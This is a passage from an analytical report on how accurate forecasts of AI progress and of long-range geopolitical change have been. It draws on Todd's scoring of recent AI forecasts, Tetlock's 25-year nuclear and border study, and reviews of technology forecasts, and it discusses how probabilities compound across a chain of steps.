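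### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared the forecasts of several groups with what happened between early 2025 and October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. According to Todd, people would have forecast well if they had expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

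| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

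Todd made his FrontierMath forecast as a member of LEAP and says he was more bullish than most. Yet AI Digest's respondents had expected scores to reach 40% a year before he expected them to reach 32%. Who takes part in a survey can therefore matter as much as how carefully the questions are worded.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. Todd gave such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the listed problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had thought there might be a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

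He blames his other misses on two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score of 2% doubles every four months, it reaches 16% in a year. Someone who sees the first two-point rise and assumes the score will keep rising two points every four months expects only 8%.

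Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing the hype. A finding that almost everyone was too cautious supports his side. He also chose the questions without a rule fixed in advance, starting from his own article and his LEAP forecasts, then adding well-known predictions by others. Of his five scored LEAP forecasts, three fell within his range and two were much too low, both on tests of mathematics or programming. That is a small sample from a period of unusually fast progress.

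Some of what he reports doesn't support his headline. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Promises that came too early

Overestimates of AI progress go back to the field's beginnings. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first guess. Muehlhauser (2016) collected these predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy to see whether past hype was a reason to discount newer forecasts.

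An early survey, conducted in 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Of these, 27% expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, and another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. The 59% who expected it by 2022 were wrong.

But Muehlhauser also found that people often exaggerate how bad the early forecasts were. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work and jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

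After about 1973, few experts said human-level AI might come soon. The boom of the early 1980s mostly involved expert systems, which applied specialists' knowledge to narrow jobs such as configuring computer orders. The history therefore looks more like one period of overconfidence among a small group of pioneers than a false alarm in every generation. That weakens the argument that today's forecasts must be wrong because AI forecasts always have been.

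More recent promises have failed for a different reason: the technology worked before people could use it widely. In 2016 Ford announced it would have fully self-driving cars in a commercial ride service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the start-up building the system. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix that year, but then had to expand city by city.

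AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad. The four that failed were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

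The success rate of one in five is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were, because the list is short and the site chose which predictions to include. The rate also counts predictions that came true late as misses. By the second quarter of 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of the code that engineers merged at Amodei's company, Anthropic. By Todd's standard, Amodei's forecast was somewhat early, at least for Anthropic's staff. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei has also said that AI will be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that forecast has about a year left to come true.

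### Test scores and effects on the world

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI's effects on the world. Most forecasts of revenue were much too low, forecasts of GDP and employment have been about right so far, and forecasts of public concern, robotaxis and the end of radiology were too high. *AI 2027* made both kinds of error. By July 2026, its measurable predictions were coming true at about 75% of the speed it had described, according to an update by Lifland and Kokotajlo, but the largest AI company was earning far more than *AI 2027* had predicted.

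Some of the contrast arises because Ford, Musk and Altman had products to sell, while AI Digest's respondents did not. Companies can overestimate their own revenue even when outsiders underestimate it. In October 2026 OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below its earlier projections, according to a TechCrunch story listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

A better explanation may be Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a more capable model does not remove outside obstacles to its use. A company can subscribe to a new model the day it comes out, so AI developers' revenue can rise within months of an improvement in capability, but replacing radiologists would require hospitals, regulators and insurers to agree. This difference also explains how revenue could grow so fast while national statistics hardly moved. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about 16-fold between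 the end of 2024 and July 2026, but $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of US output.

A forecaster who underestimated AI's test scores should expect later capabilities to arrive sooner than she had forecast, but she shouldn't necessarily bring forward her forecasts of economic effects by the same amount. Suppose that in 2025 she expected AI to score 94% on FrontierMath in 2030 and economic growth to pick up a year later. AI reached that score in 2026. If growth doesn't pick up in 2027, she was also wrong about the delay. If the delay is five years, growth will pick up in 2031, as she first expected, because her two mistakes will have cancelled out.

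Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests that measure coding and experimental skills fairly directly. AI research consists largely of coding and experiments, so this record is a good reason to suspect that they are also underestimating how soon AI could speed up research. Other steps towards a new world order, such as building robots, power stations and weapons, have more in common with hydrogen plants and robotaxis, where the same forecasters or the companies themselves expected too much.

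Very few past AI forecasts concern military power. An early one comes from a study of the US Air Force's research needs, which the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described in 1960. According to Muehlhauser, the study group estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980.

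## How accurate forecasts ten or more years ahead have been

Forecasting the world order of the 2050s means looking almost 30 years ahead, and researchers have scored very few forecasts over that long a period. The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked people in 1988 and 1997 how likely nuclear weapons and national borders were to change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadline passed in 2022.

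### Tetlock's 25-year study

The 1988 group had 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries). The 1997 group had 34, including 11 specialists in proliferation and nine in border disputes and secession. The rest were well-educated people who worked on other subjects.

The nuclear questions covered 21 possible nuclear powers in each year. Forecasters estimated the chance that each would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and carry out at least one verifiable test. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India only on the first, so five of the 42 questions (12%) ended in a change over 25 years. Tetlock asked about borders only in 1997, and nine of those 40 questions (23%) ended in a change, including the ones on Sudan and on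 Russia and Ukraine.

The table shows the Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column is the score for always giving a 0% chance of change.

| Forecast | Specialists | Others | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
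| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Across all three periods, the proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the specialists did no better than anyone else, averaging 0.097 against 0.092. Errors on borders grew 2.5 times as fast with time as errors on nuclear weapons.

The proliferation specialists scored well by distinguishing the changes that happened from those that didn't, not by predicting danger everywhere. Over 25 years, they gave the changes that happened an average chance of 72% and the rest 9%, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. When the specialists put a chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Their worst miss was Iran, which they gave a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power.

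*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and his co-authors, discusses the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for the difference. Treisman thinks expertise helps most when events have regular causes that take some study to recognise. A country needs certain materials, equipment and skills to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check which countries have them and which have reasons to want one. Borders change for many different reasons, and few people know the politics of Sudan, Spain and the Caucasus equally well.

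On this view, the arrival of capable AI may be easier to forecast than its effect on the balance of power between states. AI developers need chips, electricity and better algorithms, and trends in all three can be measured. But a country could use AI to gain power over others in many ways, so that step, like a border change, may be harder to forecast.

Averaging across people improved accuracy most for 25-year forecasts. A simple average did slightly better on these than a more complicated method that tries to combine what different people know. This somewhat supports using panels such as LEAP for distant questions, although averaging can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

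### Why this was a favourable test

Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow, rare changes to give forecasters a fair chance. A forecaster who gave every country a 0% chance of going nuclear would have scored 0.12 over 25 years, because she would have been completely wrong on 12% of the questions and completely right on the rest. One who knew in advance that 12% of the questions would end in a change, and gave every country that chance, would have scored 0.10. The specialists' 0.05 is still impressive, but much of the gap between it and 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, exists because such changes are rare.

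Predicting an abrupt change in the world order would be a much harder test, which the study mostly missed. Tetlock did not ask about borders in 1988, before the Soviet Union broke up, and by 1997 the break-up had already happened. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

The answers about nuclear war show how one sudden event could have changed the result. People who predict well while the world is stable may be the most surprised when that stability ends. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists' average Brier score on nuclear war would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

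The evidence is also limited. Three countries account for all five nuclear changes, and the 1988 group had only four specialists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. The study is good evidence that some people can forecast some political changes 25 years ahead, but only weak evidence that anyone can do so for a change with no close precedent.

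### What Tetlock's earlier study found

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported on about 280 people whose work involved forecasting. Many people believe it showed that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound called our ability to predict human affairs "impressive only in its mediocrity" before introducing the study.

In the study, experts struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and often failed to beat a simple rule that extended past rates of change. But both the non-specialists and the rule forecast much better than random guessing, and Tetlock and his colleagues say the book did not show that experts do no better than chance.

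Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but his book did not show that forecasting becomes hopeless after that point. Luke Muehlhauser, who collected the early AI predictions described in the previous section, looked up the book's scores while writing *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. On the book's scale, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% over longer periods, mostly three to five years. Few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when the scores were calculated.

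Superforecasters earned their reputation on forecasts over even shorter periods. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament in which Tetlock's team identified them, closed within one to six months. Their forecasts made roughly 375 days before a question closed were about as accurate as those made 125 days before. That is encouraging, but 375 days is much shorter than 30 years.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

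Muehlhauser wanted to know how far a funder could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He searched for past forecasts to score, but concluded for seven reasons that he could learn little from them.

Many forecasts were too vague to check. A 1964 study predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define "reliable". Other forecasts were precise, but the right records were hard to find. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans who would be 14 or older in 2000. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources with different figures, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

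Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. Words are a bad substitute for numbers. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote that phrase later said he had meant three to one against.

Even a precise probability is hard to judge without a baseline, such as a simple trend or the guesses of ordinary educated people, and most old studies have neither. Their forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy, since nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts. Few studies were experiments, so it is hard to tell why some forecasts were more accurate than others. The questions also often differ from the ones people now want answered. A good record of forecasting car fuel efficiency for the year 2000 may be weak evidence that someone can forecast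 the balance of power.

### What reviews of technology forecasts found

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tried to overcome these problems by collecting forecasts in bulk. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, they tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon affected its accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

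A larger study in 2012 had similar results. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends again did best. Both studies also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies.

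These results support extending measured trends to estimate when AI will reach a given ability, as long as the trend measures that ability. They are less useful for forecasting coercive power, which has no measured trend to extend.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered only forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy paid for the work and chose the documents, which included government reports, United Nations projections and studies by research groups. Mullins's team could check 435 forecasts. They counted a forecast as a success if its date was wrong by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A 1980 forecast that something would happen in 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1994 and 2006.

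The table leaves out 12 extreme misses and two methods with very few forecasts.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 78 | 49% |
| Trends judged without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |
| Random guess (calculated) | – | 21% |

The report's main finding is that every method beat a random guess, but the experts' 17% is below the 21% for guessing. The statistical test was for methods clearly worse than guessing. The experts passed because their shortfall was small enough to be chance, which doesn't prove they were better than guessing. Their result doesn't show that experts are useless either, since nearly all of these forecasts came from one RAND study published in 1964.

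Long-range forecasts succeeded about as often as shorter-range ones, with success rates of about 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% at over 20 years. But the scoring rule allowed larger errors over longer periods. A ten-year forecast could be three years out and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast could be nine years out. The results therefore don't show that people can date events 30 years away as precisely as events ten years away.

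Mullins also found that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This finding covers only the 236 forecasts for which the team had a date when the prediction came true. It leaves out predicted technologies that never appeared, so it can't rule out a tendency to expect too much.

Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. One of his complaints is that it treated nearly every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978 forecasters predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which seems close, but the study counted the forecast as a failure for being five years late, because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

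Other reviews suggest that accuracy depends at least as much on the subject of a forecast as on the method. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications did. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) was more positive about military technology, giving forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 an accuracy score of 0.76. But predicting that a weapon will exist is easier than predicting which country will gain power from it.

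### How risk adds up over time

Long forecasts also require people to work out how a small yearly risk accumulates. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, the chance that it doesn't happen in T years is (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1%, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%, over 25 years and 63% over 100 years. People overestimate the risk for the century if they add up the yearly risks, which gives 100%, and greatly underestimate it if they stay close to 1%.

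Tetlock and his colleagues compared each person's 10- and 25-year forecasts with what that person's five-year forecast would imply if the risk stayed constant. For example, a 20% chance of change in five years implies 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Forecasters did give higher figures for longer periods, but those whose five-year forecast was 10% or more mostly raised it too little. The proliferation specialists came closest to the constant-risk figures.

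One explanation is that people adjust their first estimate too little. Another is that they judge what a country is like instead of how likely an event is. Once someone has decided that a government is aggressive, that judgment seems to apply equally to the next five years and the next 25, even though a government with the same intentions has many more chances to act on them over the longer period.

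The formula can also be misleading, because it assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. A 24% chance of an AI-led upheaval within 30 years equals about 0.9% a year if the risk is constant, but the actual risk would probably start lower and rise as AI improved. A few early years without an upheaval would then be very weak evidence against the claim.

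Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lowers the total. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 2% a year. The average is 1% a year, which the formula turns into a 63% risk over a century. But the actual total is 43%, half of the 87% that a 2% yearly risk would produce. Applying the formula to the average forecast of a panel whose members disagree overstates the total in the same way.

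### Multiplying the four steps

The example in the first section used the same probability for all four steps of the claim, but some may be more likely than others. The figures in this table are also illustrative, not estimates, and each assumes that the earlier steps hold. The low figure for each step is 0.2 below the middle one, and the high figure is 0.2 above it.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
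|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI arrives in time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Research and growth speed up | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The gains go mainly to some countries | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| The leaders turn them into power over others | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **All four happen** | **0.7%** | **6%** | **24%** |

The middle case is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06. Adding 0.2 to each step makes the total about four times as large, and subtracting 0.2 makes it about an eighth as large. So if two people disagree only moderately about each step, one could still think the claim has a real chance of being true while the other dismisses it.

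A single overall probability can also hide disagreement. Tetlock and his colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would be a nuclear power by 2007. One gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses those two numbers. Both arrive at 18%, though they disagree about both steps. When forecasters publish their probability for each step, others can find out which part they got wrong.

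### When multiplication misleads

Multiplying the probabilities works only if people assume the earlier steps have happened when they judge the later ones. This is hard because they have to imagine a world that has already changed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be as powerful as its enthusiasts expect. If it does, the four steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7; otherwise, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

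Someone who judges each step separately will average the two cases and get 50%, 60%, 50% and 40%. Multiplying these gives 6%, as before. But the chance of all four steps is 40% if AI is very powerful and 0.1% if it isn't, so the true answer is about 20%. The 6% is too low because the steps share a cause. If capable AI arrives, AI is more likely to be very powerful, which makes the other steps more likely too.

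One development can also make another less likely. If companies released their best models for anyone to run, growth might speed up in many countries, but the gains would be less likely to go mainly to a few. A forecaster who ignored this would make the total too high.

Other routes to an upheaval also raise the total. In the middle case, the chance of an upheaval once capable AI has arrived is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. But AI could also shift power without an economic boom, through a new weapon, a coup in a leading country or a war started by a side that fears losing the race. Suppose these routes would cause an upheaval in 10% of the cases where the main route didn't. The chance once capable AI has arrived would then be 12% + 0.88 × 10%, or about 21%. If weaker AI also had a 4% chance of upending the world order in the cases where capable AI didn't arrive, the overall chance would be 0.5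 × 21% + 0.5 × 4%, or about 12%, twice the original 6%.

The number of steps also affects the result. Someone who splits the argument into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance gets 11% overall. That may be correct, or several of the steps may be the same uncertainty under different names. A chain is most useful for finding out where people disagree, and its total deserves much less trust than the estimates for individual steps.

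Forecasts that depend on a condition are also harder to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale instability, but he assumed that NATO would dissolve. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast argues that the forecast was "actually quite accurate" because NATO survived and grew. That seems too generous, since a forecast is untested if its condition never occurred. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a major slowdown would leave them untested too.

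### Putting a probability on something without precedent

Researchers disagree about how to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and some doubt that a single figure is useful.

Forecasters can estimate how likely an event is by counting how often similar events have happened, but it is hard to choose which events are similar. Three countries became declared nuclear powers during Tetlock's study. That is a rate of 12% among the countries on his lists of suspects, but only about 1.5% among all of the world's roughly 200 countries, most of which were never likely to build a bomb.

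For AI, one could count earlier technologies that moved a country's share of world output by eight points in a generation. None of the cases in the first section did so. A common rule puts the chance of something that has never happened in n attempts at 1 ÷ (n + 2). Counting steam, electricity and computers as the attempts gives one in five, and counting ten technologies gives one in twelve. One could instead count all large shifts of power, which are much more common, but most of them came from wars and political collapse. The history doesn't show which comparison is right, because the disagreement is largely about whether AI is just another technology.

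Another approach is to trust a model of causes, which makes sense when the causes are well understood, as they partly were for nuclear proliferation. In 1997 one forecaster reasoned that many countries could build a bomb but strong forces deterred them, and that the exceptions would be South Asia and North Korea, where nationalism would outweigh sanctions. The forecast was right because it identified both the ability to build a bomb and the motive. Models of AI and growth also identify causes, and they can cover situations without precedent. But their results, like those of Sytsma's simulations, depend on quantities that nobody has measured. These models are therefore most useful for showing what would have to be true for AI to upend the world order, and much less reliable for estimating how likely that is.

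Critics think people take such numbers too seriously. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes the distant forecasts in one tournament as closer to opinion polls than to predictions. A poll of informed people still has some value, but a 6% from such a poll has less evidence behind it than a 6% that an insurance company calculates from thousands of similar cases.

The statistician Nassim Taleb and his co-authors raise a more fundamental objection, that forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for rare disasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that tournaments never aimed to measure such extreme risks, and that people can improve ordinary forecasts while also preparing for disasters. Their tournaments mostly asked about events with a likelihood between 10% and 90%, so a good record on them is little evidence of skill with risks of one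 in a thousand. The scores also leave out the size of the harm, so a 1% risk of losing a province and a 1% risk of losing a war would score the same, though they call for very different preparations.

Better scoring could help a little. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, almost the same, though the second person thought it was 100 times less likely. A logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would be 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. Tetlock and his colleagues recommend this kind of score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes people who dismiss them. But many catastrophes would still have to happen before the score could identify good forecasters.

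Governments can sometimes plan without a precise probability. The US National Academies warn that a disruptive technology can arrive abruptly, be hard to foresee and alter the global balance of power. A government could therefore look for measures that help under many futures, as RAND's rideout strategy does. It would still need a rough idea of the odds to decide how much to spend. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in an upheaval, it is worth the money whenever the chance of an upheaval is above 5%. A government would make the same choice at 6% as at 24%, so it would only have to decide whether the chance was as low as the 0.7% in the low case. More drastic measures require a much higher probability. Suppose a preventive attack was certain to work but would do half as much harm as the upheaval it prevented. It would make sense only if the upheaval was more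 than 50% likely.
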